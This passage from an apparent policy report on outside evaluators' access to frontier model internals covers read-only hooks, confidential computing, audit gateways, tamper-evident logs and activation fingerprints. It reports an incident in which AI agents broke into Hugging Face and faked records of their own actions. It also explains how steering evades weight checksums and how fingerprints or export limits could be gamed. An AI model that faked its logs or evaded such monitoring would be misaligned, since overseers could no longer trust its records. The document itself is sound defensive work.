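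There is a good case for letting auditors who are not fully detached look inside a model. Safety testing is supposed to lead to corrections, and companies routinely hire security specialists to break into their systems and explain how to fix them. METR also tells labs about the faults it finds in their monitoring. If only fully detached auditors had this access, OpenAI might get less help with faults it could fix before release. OpenAI has also been open about who the main audience is, and three other assessors are working on related questions.

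The reply justifies the work but doesn't make it an independent audit. OpenAI could fairly cite Goodfire's findings as evidence that specialists helped it find and fix problems, but not as independent evidence that the corrected model is safe, unless someone else checks with different tools. That check would be hard to arrange at present because none of the other three has listed access to internals. Goodfire is the only outside party known to be reading OpenAI's activations, and it reports mainly to OpenAI.

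Goodfire could reduce the problem by publishing a list of which of its findings OpenAI used in training. Another assessor could then test the corrected model with detectors that weren't used in the correction. The sections of OpenAI's protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods could also cover future employment or a purchase.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can do when they have records but not the model. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, worked at OpenAI's offices to find out how its agents had behaved. They had planned to stay two days but stayed six.

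Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. This was more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

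The investigators also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records, because systems had reset or runs had ended early. The agents had learned to fake records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts under review (roughly 90 of the 1,300), the commands and results didn't match what had happened.

With access to the model, the investigators could have restarted it many times from just before an important decision. If it attacked in 40 of 100 reruns, the original attack was probably not due to chance. They could also have removed one sentence from the instructions to see whether the rate fell. Neither experiment needs access to internals. With permission to observe the internals, they could have looked for signs that the model represented itself as leaving its test environment. With permission to modify a test copy, they could have suppressed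 that representation and run the model again.

None of this would have recovered the missing records, and a rerun can't exactly reproduce a live network of other agents. But transcripts alone mostly show what the agents did and what they wrote about it, and these agents had tampered with some of the evidence. The investigators did ask, while on site, how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited.

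OpenAI and METR had no standing arrangement for such an investigation at the time. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators already inside a lab when something goes wrong could start sooner, because the contracts and permissions would be in place. To help in a case like this one, those permissions would have to cover the model as well as its logs.

### Whether equal access should include changing a model

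Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, propose as a general rule that embedded evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Under their proposal, the developer would also grant anything else the evaluators ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them.

The paper recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Unresolved serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

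Outsiders with equal access can modify models to the same extent as comparable employees. At a lab with well-divided permissions, an alignment researcher could observe the model and change test copies but couldn't change the version that customers use. An outsider with equal access would have all the permissions that the audit questions in the previous section require. At a lab that lets senior researchers start production training runs or edit shared weights, an outsider with equal access could do so too.

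Giving an outsider any write access is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a remote evaluator's access might steal weights, remove safeguards or insert backdoors. They see this as a reason to bring evaluators on site, where the lab controls the devices and can supervise the work. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

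Charnock and colleagues also describe how the European Central Bank inspects banks. Its inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. A bank inspector can add up a ledger by reading it, but an AI evaluator often can't tell whether a model uses a piece of information without changing its activations. A lab could therefore cite bank inspections as a reason to bar evaluators from changing the live model, which they don't need to alter, but not as a reason to bar them from changing test copies.

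Equal access should therefore cover only observing a model and intervening on isolated test copies. An evaluator who could also edit the production model might have to audit their own changes, and the lab could blame the evaluator for any later fault. Evaluators also shouldn't need that power to get a dangerous model withdrawn. Charnock and colleagues' route through the board and then a government would usually be slower than letting the evaluator shut the model down, but it leaves the decision with people who are accountable for it. Evaluators do need to read the records of who changed the live model, so they can check whether the version they tested is the one in use.

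Giving evaluators the same access as a lab's staff still wouldn't let them steer a test copy if the staff never do so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Labs could then grant the permissions needed to test each claim. If a lab claims that its model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the evaluator should get a test copy to check this, even if no employee has used one for that purpose.

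### What governments can demand

European law gives a government body the clearest power to demand access. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the developer's information isn't enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article doesn't mention activations or weights, but the Commission could argue that "technical means" covers them. The article also doesn't mention changing a model, even a copy.

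Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market, but the developer makes any change. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision on these fines was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

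The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further on testing methods, listing fine-tuning among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities. As Charnock and colleagues note, it also commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. There are exceptions, such as when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, signatories are to give some independent evaluators access to the most capable version of a model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This commitment comes closest to an expectation that outsiders can study a modified model, but a developer can meet it by making the modified version itself, as OpenAI did with its helpful-only models.

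In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law. Charnock and colleagues quote both provisions, and neither mentions access to a model's internals or a right to change them. An auditor could probably do much of the compliance check from documents. California's SB 53 requires developers to send summaries to a state office, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement doesn't give the state access to the models.

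Government testing institutes have mostly relied on agreements with companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. The institute had access to the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. So even a government institute had different read access to two companies' models in the same study, which makes their results harder to compare.

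The UK institute has also used models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests, including one by the institute. Giving an evaluator a model without refusals carries some of the risk of write access, even if the evaluator never changes a weight, because the model must be contained just as carefully no matter who removed the refusals.

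The institute's US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These covered access to major new models before and after release, and the public announcement did not mention internals or modification. Nothing that governments and companies have published about these laws and agreements describes an express government power to modify a developer's model.

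### Customers and researchers who steer models

Members of the public can steer some models without working for a lab or signing an evaluation agreement. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, has let visitors choose a labelled direction from a sparse autoencoder, set its strength and compare the steered answer with the unsteered one. Visitors can both observe and intervene, but each change affects only the request of the visitor who makes it.

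The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, offers much finer control. It runs large open models on shared machines, and researchers send it short programs that read or replace activations while the model processes their prompts. Several researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, so the service has to prevent one person's intervention from affecting another's results. A host can thus permit detailed experiments without handing over the weights file or letting anyone permanently change it. A closed lab could offer evaluators something similar, but it would need stronger protection for its secrets, since the weights of these open models are already public.

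Commercial services have offered steering. In December 2024, Goodfire launched an interface that let developers find directions in Llama models and strengthen or weaken them. A business that wants a different style can find this quicker than fine-tuning, but it may not know what else the change affects. The "brand identity" direction, for example, also weakened refusals. The service should therefore test the steered model before the customer's users reach it.

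Anthropic let the public try a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, for about a day in May 2024. The company had strengthened the model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. Users had to opt in, and they could not adjust the steering or see any activations. Under the permission classes used here, Anthropic's staff intervened on a live model for a limited time, and the public gained no new permission.

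Customers of closed models have more often been given fine-tuning. OpenAI, for instance, opened it to developers for GPT-4o in August 2024. The customer supplies examples, OpenAI trains the model on its own servers, and the customer can use the altered version but doesn't receive its weights or activations. Fine-tuning lets the customer change stored weights for everyone who uses the customer's product. The published terms for OpenAI's four embedded assessors don't mention this power for any of them, though the assessors can read training records and unreleased models' reasoning, which the customer can't. Labs have good commercial reasons for this arrangement, since a fine-tuning service earns money and returns only text. But a lab that already lets paying customers retrain a model on its servers can hardly argue that it would be unsafe to let an evaluator on its own premises fine-tune an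 isolated copy.

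## Enforcing the division through access control

A contract can forbid an evaluator from changing a model, but one mistaken line of code can still change it. To let someone read a model without changing it, or change a copy without changing the original, a lab needs software that checks each request and limits what the resulting program can do.

### From login to result

Suppose an outside auditor wants to steer a model away from suspecting that it is being tested. A system that separates authority to inspect from authority to modify could handle the request in six steps. The sequence is this report's own synthesis.

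1. The auditor logs in with a personal account and a hardware key. With a shared account, the system couldn't tell whose permissions to check.
2. The auditor submits a program to a gateway, a server that stands between people and models. The gateway works out which operations the program contains and compares them with the auditor's permission classes. It refuses anything it can't classify.
3. The gateway chooses the model. A program that changes anything goes to a test copy.
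4. The program runs under an account that can't open the weight file or connect to the internet.
5. A filter examines the results. It might release the rate at which the steered model misbehaved but hold back the raw activations.
6. The system deletes the test copy, along with any saved activations and temporary files.

The third step shouldn't be left to the auditor, because an auditor who mistyped the model's name could steer the model that customers use.

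### Why ordinary research code doesn't divide the powers

Researchers usually reach a model's internals through a *hook*, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer and receives that layer's values. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example for Llama-3.1-8B in PyTorch, the most common programming library for this work. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the hook contains one line:

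`input[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10`

It sets three neurons to 10 at the last token, and the model inverts its answer, producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Turn the line around and it only reads:

`saved = input[0][:, -1, neurons]`

A PyTorch hook that inspects a model's internal values receives the same values as a hook that modifies them, and PyTorch has no read-only setting for them. Anyone who can install the first kind of hook can therefore install the second. Researchers can also change a model by accident, because many PyTorch commands come in two versions that differ only by an underscore. For example, `mul` multiplies an array and returns a new one, while `mul_` overwrites the original.

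### How NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric handle a request

NNsight is a Python library for experiments on model internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service, runs those experiments on large open models. A researcher writes code as if the model's internal values were already available, and can add `remote=True` to send the same code to NDIF.

In the 2024 design, NNsight converts the code into an *intervention graph*, which lists the researcher's operations and how they connect to the model's. Let V be the values the model computes and A its operations, and let V′ and A′ be the researcher's. Two sets of connections join them:

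G ⊆ V × A′ (getters) and S ⊆ V′ × A (setters).

A getter carries a value from the model into the researcher's calculation, and a setter carries a value back into the model. Recording the three neurons takes a getter, and setting them to 10 takes both a getter and a setter.

NNsight writes the graph as text and sends it to NDIF, where a router passes it to the machines that already hold the model. If the model is spread over several machines, each receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights. The machines run the researcher's operations between the model's own operations. When they finish, the researcher's computer downloads only the values that the code marked with `.save()`.

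Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list a wide range of allowed operations, including custom attention mechanisms, gradients, weight updates, training loops and all 217 of PyTorch's basic array operations. Researchers work with a copy of the parameters, so one person's weight update doesn't alter the model that others are using.

NDIF checks whether a researcher may use a model, but doesn't restrict what they may do with it. Before sending a request, a researcher has to download a description of the model from Hugging Face, where the model's provider decides who gets access. Anyone with access can both read and overwrite the model's internals, so in this report's terms, every user has permission to observe and to intervene on a test copy. This suits a research service for open models, but it gives a lab no way to grant only permission to observe.

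Garçon, an older system at Anthropic, protected researchers from each other by giving each one a separate instance of the model. Sharing an instance was unsafe because researchers could run arbitrary code inside hooks. Separate instances of a large model are expensive, but for an evaluator who will modify the model, they are a simpler safeguard than trying to foresee everything the code might do.

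### What a read-only mode would need

A read-only mode would have been fairly easy to add with the 2024 graphs. The server could refuse any graph with a setter (requiring S = ∅), any weight update, and any change to a gradient. The check has to run on the server because researchers could switch it off on their own computers.

Later versions make it harder. As the *NNsight AI Agent Guide* explains, the researcher's code now runs as real PyTorch in a thread of its own, which waits until the model reaches the requested layer. According to the documentation for *nnsight* version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, reading a layer's output gives the real array. These two lines would therefore wipe out a layer:

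`x = layer.output`
`x.mul_(0)`

NDIF's documentation describes a whitelist of Python modules. A whitelist can keep a program away from files and networks, but an interpretability experiment needs PyTorch, and a single PyTorch command can overwrite an activation. A filter that looked for assignments to a layer's output would miss such a command, because it changes the activation without an assignment.

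The safer fix is to give the researcher's code a copy of each activation and run that code in a separate process with no connection back to the model. Then `x.mul_(0)` zeroes only the copy. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and activations of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, the copy takes 20 megabytes per layer, which is small for the machines involved.

A copied activation loses its link to the computation that produced it, and PyTorch needs that link to calculate gradients. So the server would have to compute gradients itself and return copies of those too. It would also have to disable NNsight's functions for skipping a layer and for making an edit persist across runs.

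Even then, a slow probe could delay a live model's answer to a customer, because NNsight pauses the model until the researcher's code requests another value or finishes. To avoid this, the server should put the copy in a queue and keep the model running. NDIF doesn't appear to offer a read-only mode of this kind, and its users have little need for one.

### Limits on what leaves the server

A read-only mode prevents tampering but not theft, since a program that can only read a model's internals could still save everything it reads. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) suggests capping how much data users of a closed model can download. Researchers could still do nearly all their work, because they can run calculations on the server and download only the results. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. If all users together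 could download 1 gigabyte a day, copying the model would take about five and a half years.

The same cap gives little protection to anything small. The final layer of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and activations of 10,000 numbers has a billion weights, so someone could export it in two days. A steering vector for the same model is only 20 kilobytes. The model's width, which labs often treat as a trade secret, is a single number, which no cap on volume would stop. A lab therefore has to limit the kinds of results people can export as well as the amount.

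Releasing only averages helps less than it seems to. Suppose the average probe score is 0.200 over 50 conversations and 0.210 after someone adds one more. The new conversation's score must be

51 × 0.210 − 50 × 0.200 = 0.71.

For customer text, the filter should refuse averages over groups that overlap this closely, which means remembering what it has already released.

*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes an enforcement layer for this sort of release. The layer covers excessive, unauthorised or replayed requests, but according to the draft, someone with legitimate access can still train another model on ordinary answers. A similar limit applies to an evaluator's findings, because no filter can release a useful result without revealing something about the model.

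### Four ways to give access

In the simplest design, the lab writes a fixed menu of programs, such as one that returns a probe score at layer 20, and the evaluator chooses among them. The evaluator can't overwrite anything unless the lab has included a program that does so. But the evaluator can run only what the lab thought to include, and a lab that has overlooked a problem has probably also left out the measurement that would reveal it.

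Existing tools could supply much of a menu. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute, works only with the vectors that pass between layers. It is fast enough to complete an evaluation on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on four machines. Ko and Chen (2026) note in *vLLM.hook* that the software that companies use to serve models has limited support for extracting or modifying internals. Researchers find this inconvenient, but it lets a lab add only the reading functions to its live service.

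A restricted language for experiments, such as NNsight's original graphs, lets evaluators write tests that the lab never thought of. On-site work gives them the most freedom, since they can use the lab's own tools and ask its staff for help. Brundage and colleagues describe *clean rooms*, which are isolated environments for sensitive analysis, and *clean teams*, whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. Neither safeguard stops an on-site evaluator from changing a model. That depends on whether the lab's staff tools separate inspection from modification, and tools that use ordinary hooks allow both.

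The fourth design, *confidential computing*, uses hardware that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts what the program is working on and can issue a signed statement, an *attestation*, of exactly which code it loaded. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes using the technique to protect customers' text, the model's weights or both.

| Design | How it separates reading from changing | Main weakness |
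|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The lab offers only programs that read | Evaluators can't pursue an unexpected finding |
| Restricted language | The server refuses programs with setters | Flexible languages are hard to check |
| On-site work | The lab's own account permissions | The lab can watch the test, and staff tools may not divide the powers |
| Confidential computing | Both sides approve a program that only reads | The hardware proves which program ran, not that the program is harmless |

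Confidential computing, in the last row, separates authority to inspect from authority to modify only when it is combined with a menu or a restricted language. If the approved program steers the model, the chip will attest to a steered run just as it would to an unsteered one.

### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines three components in what it calls a "de facto glass-box" architecture. Confidential computing shields the model from the test's owner and the test from the model's owner. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the evaluator "analytical signals" from inside the model without revealing the raw parameters. All output then passes through a controlled export pipeline, which is meant to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

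The proposal includes a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks, and three deployment options that differ in whom the parties have to trust. It describes the shielding hardware as ready for production. The instrumentation interface is still only a design, and the paper calls for a pilot facility to build and test it. The formal claims therefore concern a system that doesn't fully exist yet. They also mostly concern secrecy, and a bound on extraction doesn't limit how far an evaluator can alter the model.

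Pour Demain, a policy institute in Brussels, has tested a design that is at least very similar. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the work, which Alejandro Tlaie Boria leads at the institute. It ran on a platform sold by Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's own company. The design offers four functions: capturing activations, steering, computing gradients with respect to the input, and analysing which of a model's specialised sub-networks handles each token. Steering needs a test copy, but the other three need only permission to observe. A lab that wanted to divide the powers could therefore approve two programs, one with the steering function and one without.

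The team ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors with vLLM-Lens attached. Shielding made the runs 33% to 38% slower, compared with the usual slowdown of about 5% to 7%. The extra slowdown comes mostly from how commands are sent to the graphics processors, rather than from reading activations. Serving software normally records the commands for producing one token and replays them, but replay skips the hooks, so vLLM-Lens has to turn it off. The main processor then sends hundreds of separate commands for each token over an encrypted link, and the encryption slows each one.

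That percentage doesn't include the slowdown from turning off replay. McCann-Sayles and Verma list times for the same task of 0.445 seconds with ordinary software, 1.567 seconds with the interpretability tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and shielding. A shielded inspection was almost five times as slow as ordinary use, though most of the slowdown came from the tool and would also affect an unshielded inspection. This hardly matters for an audit of a few thousand prompts, but it would be prohibitive for a probe on every customer conversation. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under inspection, but leave this to future work.

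ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing isn't sufficient on its own to secure a whole system. It wants providers to attest to every component that the security depends on.

### Keeping secrets in both directions

Labs are not the only party with something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner, with P_E and R_M the other way round. There is a mutual privacy problem when

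P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

An evaluator may need activations that the lab wants to hide. The lab wants to read the evaluator's program to check that it won't steal weights, but the evaluator wants to hide the questions in it because the lab could train on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark used only a "semi-private" set of questions to test OpenAI's o3, because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's interface. They argue that existing methods of outside evaluation rarely protect the evaluator.

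They also count assurances as information, for example that the tested model is the one customers get. Some assurances reveal little private information. An arbitrary identification number can show that two tests used the same version of a model without revealing anything else about it.

If a lab enforces a read-only rule by having staff check the evaluator's code for changes to the model, the evaluator loses their privacy. With a restricted language, a program inside the shielded hardware could check for setters instead. The lab would learn that the test only reads, but not what it looks for.

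*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar approach to ordinary benchmarks. The attestation includes fingerprints of the weights and code, ties the results to an approved version of the audit, and lets users check later that they are talking to the audited model. The design also requires that nothing carry over from one run to the next, which would automatically remove a leftover steering vector.

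*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial run in which Anthropic and the UK's institute could each approve or deny every computation. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was in place, but it used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither party had a real secret to protect. In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reported the first such evaluation of a proprietary model near the frontier. Both sides brought confidential assets to that evaluation, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

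The 2026 evaluation ran benchmarks, so it provides good evidence for two-way secrecy but little evidence about controlled access to internals. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the shielded hardware's operating system to check it against the published source, because the build uses private signing keys. According to *Double Blind Evals*, legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, not computing. Automatic checks for setters could shorten the code review, at least for programs that only read.

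### Three classic security models

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model of secrecy in the 1970s for the US Air Force. It gives people and files levels, such as secret and top secret. Nobody may read a file above their level, and nobody may write to a file below it, since that could leak what they know. A lab could put weights at the top, activations in the middle and summary statistics at the bottom. But every answer to a customer depends on the secret weights, so strict secrecy rules would prevent the AI model from ever replying and an auditor from ever publishing a finding. A lab has to make exceptions for both, and the export filter is one. The basic rules also let people write to files above their level, so a junior employee who wasn't allowed to read the weights could overwrite them.

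Kenneth Biba reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In his strict version, nobody may alter data more trusted than they are, and nobody may rely on data less trusted than they are. The first rule suits an auditor, who can then read the production weights but not alter them. The second rule works badly for language models, because developers train them on text from the open internet and customers can type anything into them. If a model can be no more trusted than its least trusted input, every model would sit at the lowest level, and the levels would no longer distinguish an approved checkpoint from a tampered one.

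David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on commercial accounting. People may alter important data only through approved procedures, and the system records which person may run which procedure on which data. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, which is the same idea as dual approval. This model is the closest fit of the three because its records can state permissions such as "this auditor may run this steering program on this test copy." Its weakness is that it relies on a test of whether the data is valid, such as an accountant's check that the books balance before and after each transaction. A checksum can confirm that a weight file is the approved one, but nobody has a test that shows whether the approved weights contain a hidden loyalty.

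A lab can use Bell and LaPadula's levels to control exports, apply Biba's ban on altering more trusted data, and keep the records Clark and Wilson require for every change to a model.

### A policy for a four-week audit

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that everyone adopt the same black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Shared terms would make contracts easier to negotiate, but a gateway needs rules that specify layers, operations and exports. The following illustrative policy lets an auditor read two layers, steer only test copies, and export summaries, for a model whose activations have 10,000 numbers.

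| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | Four named auditors, each with a personal account and hardware key |
| Period | 28 days, after which all permissions end and the lab deletes any remaining copies |
| Model | One checkpoint, identified by its checksum |
| Reading | Activations at layers 20 and 40, on prompts the auditors supply |
| Changing | Any vector at any strength, at layers 20 and 40 of a test copy, with no fine-tuning |
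| Live model | No access to internals |
| Export | Rates, average scores and measures of accuracy, up to 20 numbers per request and 100 requests a day for the whole team |
| Text | The copy's answers stay on the lab's premises, where auditors can read them, and a person reviews any quotation for the report |
| Anything else | Refused, with an appeal to a named member of staff within two working days |

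The policy doesn't limit the strength of the steering, because the copy doesn't serve users and a limit would only hinder the research. It limits exports by size as well as by kind, because a steering vector is usually the difference between two averages, and a rule that allowed all averages would allow an auditor to export one. An auditor could still smuggle out a vector in pieces, as 10,000 separate "average scores", but this would use the team's whole export allowance for five days, and somebody should notice.

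On the third day, an auditor asks to run a lie-detection probe at layer 20 on 2,000 invented prompts and export the AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The gateway approves the request automatically because the program reads a permitted layer and overwrites nothing.

A week later, another auditor finds a direction at layer 40 that seems to represent "this is a test". The auditor asks to subtract it on a test copy, repeat the run with ten random vectors of the same length, and export the direction and the 12 misbehaviour rates, including one for the unsteered model. The gateway creates a copy, runs the experiment and releases the rates. It blocks the export of the direction, which is 10,000 numbers, but stores it under a name so the rest of the team can use it on the server until the audit ends.

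In the last week, the auditors worry that the copy may not behave like the product, and ask to steer 1% of live conversations for an hour. The gateway blocks this because it would change real customers' answers. The appeal should fail too. The worry is reasonable, but the auditors can test it by sending the same prompts to the unsteered copy and, from an ordinary customer account, to the product. If the two sets of answers differ more than answers from repeated runs of the copy do, the lab has to explain why before anyone applies the steering results to the product.

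## Logging changes and testing whether the division holds

The gateway in the four-week audit can block a request that it identifies as forbidden, but it can't show that nobody reached the model by another route, or that an engineer with a valid permission used that permission only as agreed. To check for these problems, a lab needs a record of what people did, a way to compare the record with the models it is running, and occasional tests of both.

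### What a log entry must contain

A log entry should let a stranger work out, months later, what changed and who allowed it. The fields below are a synthesis, filled in for a one-hour steering trial. A *digest* is a checksum that is impractical to forge, because finding a second file with the same digest would take too much computing.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person or agent | Service engineer B, from a personal account |
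| Model | Digests of the weight file, the serving code and the configuration |
| Operation | Add a vector during the run |
| Layer and reach | Layer 40, every token, 1% of conversations |
| Vector or edit | Digest of the vector, its strength, and where the lab keeps the full copy |
| Approval | Auditor C, for 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Result | 4,112 conversations affected, vector off at 15:00 |

The gateway should write the log entry, because whoever made the change may have a reason to misdescribe it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned to fake records of their own actions.

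The log is sensitive. Anyone who obtains a stored vector that suppresses refusals could use it immediately, and a stored prompt may contain a customer's medical history. The vectors and prompts should therefore be kept in a separate store that records everyone who opens it, while security staff, alignment auditors and embedded evaluators should be able to read the log's descriptions. Other staff should see the entries under their own names, since they are the most likely to notice that someone else has used their account. Nobody should be able to edit or delete an entry, and the people who run the log shouldn't have permission to change models.

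### A chain of three entries

A *hash chain* makes later alterations visible. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so that

dₙ = H(entryₙ, dₙ₋₁),

where H is the function that computes digests. The digests in this example are invented and much too short. Real ones usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor A reads layer 20 on 2,000 prompts | None | 4f1a |
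| 2 | Engineer B turns on vector 7 at layer 40, approved by auditor C | 4f1a | 9c3e |
| 3 | The server turns off vector 7 | 9c3e | 27d8 |

Suppose engineer B later changes "vector 7" in the second entry to "vector 8". The digest of that entry becomes, say, b605, but the third entry still contains 9c3e, so anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch.

Engineer B could also rewrite the third entry to contain b605, which would change the last digest from 27d8. An insider who controls the whole log can rebuild it this way from any point, or cut entries off the end. The lab should therefore send the latest digest every hour to someone who can't alter the log, such as an embedded evaluator. That person learns nothing about the entries but can later prove it if the lab changes them. The chain doesn't help if nobody logged the event.

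### What to keep in full

How much to store depends on the size of the numbers. Take a model with 80 layers, whose activations have 8,192 numbers each, at two bytes a number. The activations for one token take

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB, counting only the vector that leaves each layer. A million tokens take about 1.3 TB, and a busy service might produce that many in seconds.

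A lab can log every change to a model in full, because the records are small enough to store. In a model with perhaps 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, a steering vector for one layer has 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each, or about 16 KB. A rank-one edit to a square matrix of that width takes twice as much. A fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes about 140 GB, but the lab would want to keep that copy as a backup anyway.

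The lab has to log most reads by description, recording who ran which program and on which checkpoint, layers and prompts. An investigator who has the checkpoint and the prompts can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. Once the lab deletes a customer's text, the investigator can no longer do this and has only the description. The lab should also keep a copy of whatever left the server, which in the four-week audit was at most 2,000 numbers a day.

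### Checksums, signatures and provenance

Changing a single weight changes the digest of the file. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to regularly compare the digests of the models they are serving with approved reference digests, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an attacker who controls the server could report the expected digest.

Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not that anyone approved them. To record approval, the approver uses a private key to compute a *digital signature* from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records for every checkpoint, including its data sources, training settings and test results. If each record also includes the digest of the checkpoint that this one was made from, the lab can trace the production model back to the start of training. An attacker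 who steals an approver's private key can forge that person's approval, so the two approvers should keep their keys on separate devices.

Routine conversions also change the digest of a model's file. For example, labs often round a model's weights to fewer bits before serving it, a step called *quantization*. They have to log each conversion as a separate change, and someone other than the engineer who did the conversion should repeat it and compare the results. Otherwise the engineer could easily slip in an edit at the same time.

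Checking is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved digest to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the weights, gradients, settings, random seeds and data for each step, but expect storage to become a serious bottleneck. For the 70-billion-weight model, 100,000 steps would produce 14 petabytes of weights alone. Saving the weights every 1,000 steps would cut that to 14 terabytes. An auditor could then pick an interval at random, rerun it from the saved weights with the recorded data and seeds, and check whether the result matches the next saved weights.

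That works well only if training is repeatable, and normally it isn't quite. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Graphics processors change the order depending on how busy they are. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

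One partial solution is to check pieces of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides the computation into blocks and records the activations at their boundaries, with digests. A customer can then choose a block and recompute it inside shielded hardware, allowing for rounding differences. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), this adds 14% to 83% overhead.

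### Why the weights' checksum can't detect steering

Because steering leaves the weight file unchanged, a lab that checks only the weights could serve a steered model for months while every comparison showed no change.

The next step is to sign the serving code and its configuration too, including the system prompt, and to have the server refuse anything unsigned. This would catch a vector that someone added to a settings file, but not one that an intruder wrote directly into the memory of a running server, or one that approved code loads from an unapproved place. To catch those, the lab has to run an approved copy of the model on the same text and compare the results.

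*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint of the activations. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the last layer's activation and their positions. Each record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 MB for a million tokens. The verifier then processes the whole answer at once, which is faster than generating it token by token, and compares its values with the recorded ones. One of its tests raises an alarm if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially in size.

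Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no misses in their tests on changed models, prompts and precision. Different chips and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. They warn that small prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that this kind of fingerprint shows that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A dishonest operator could write the answer with a steered model, run the approved model over it, and submit the approved model's fingerprints.

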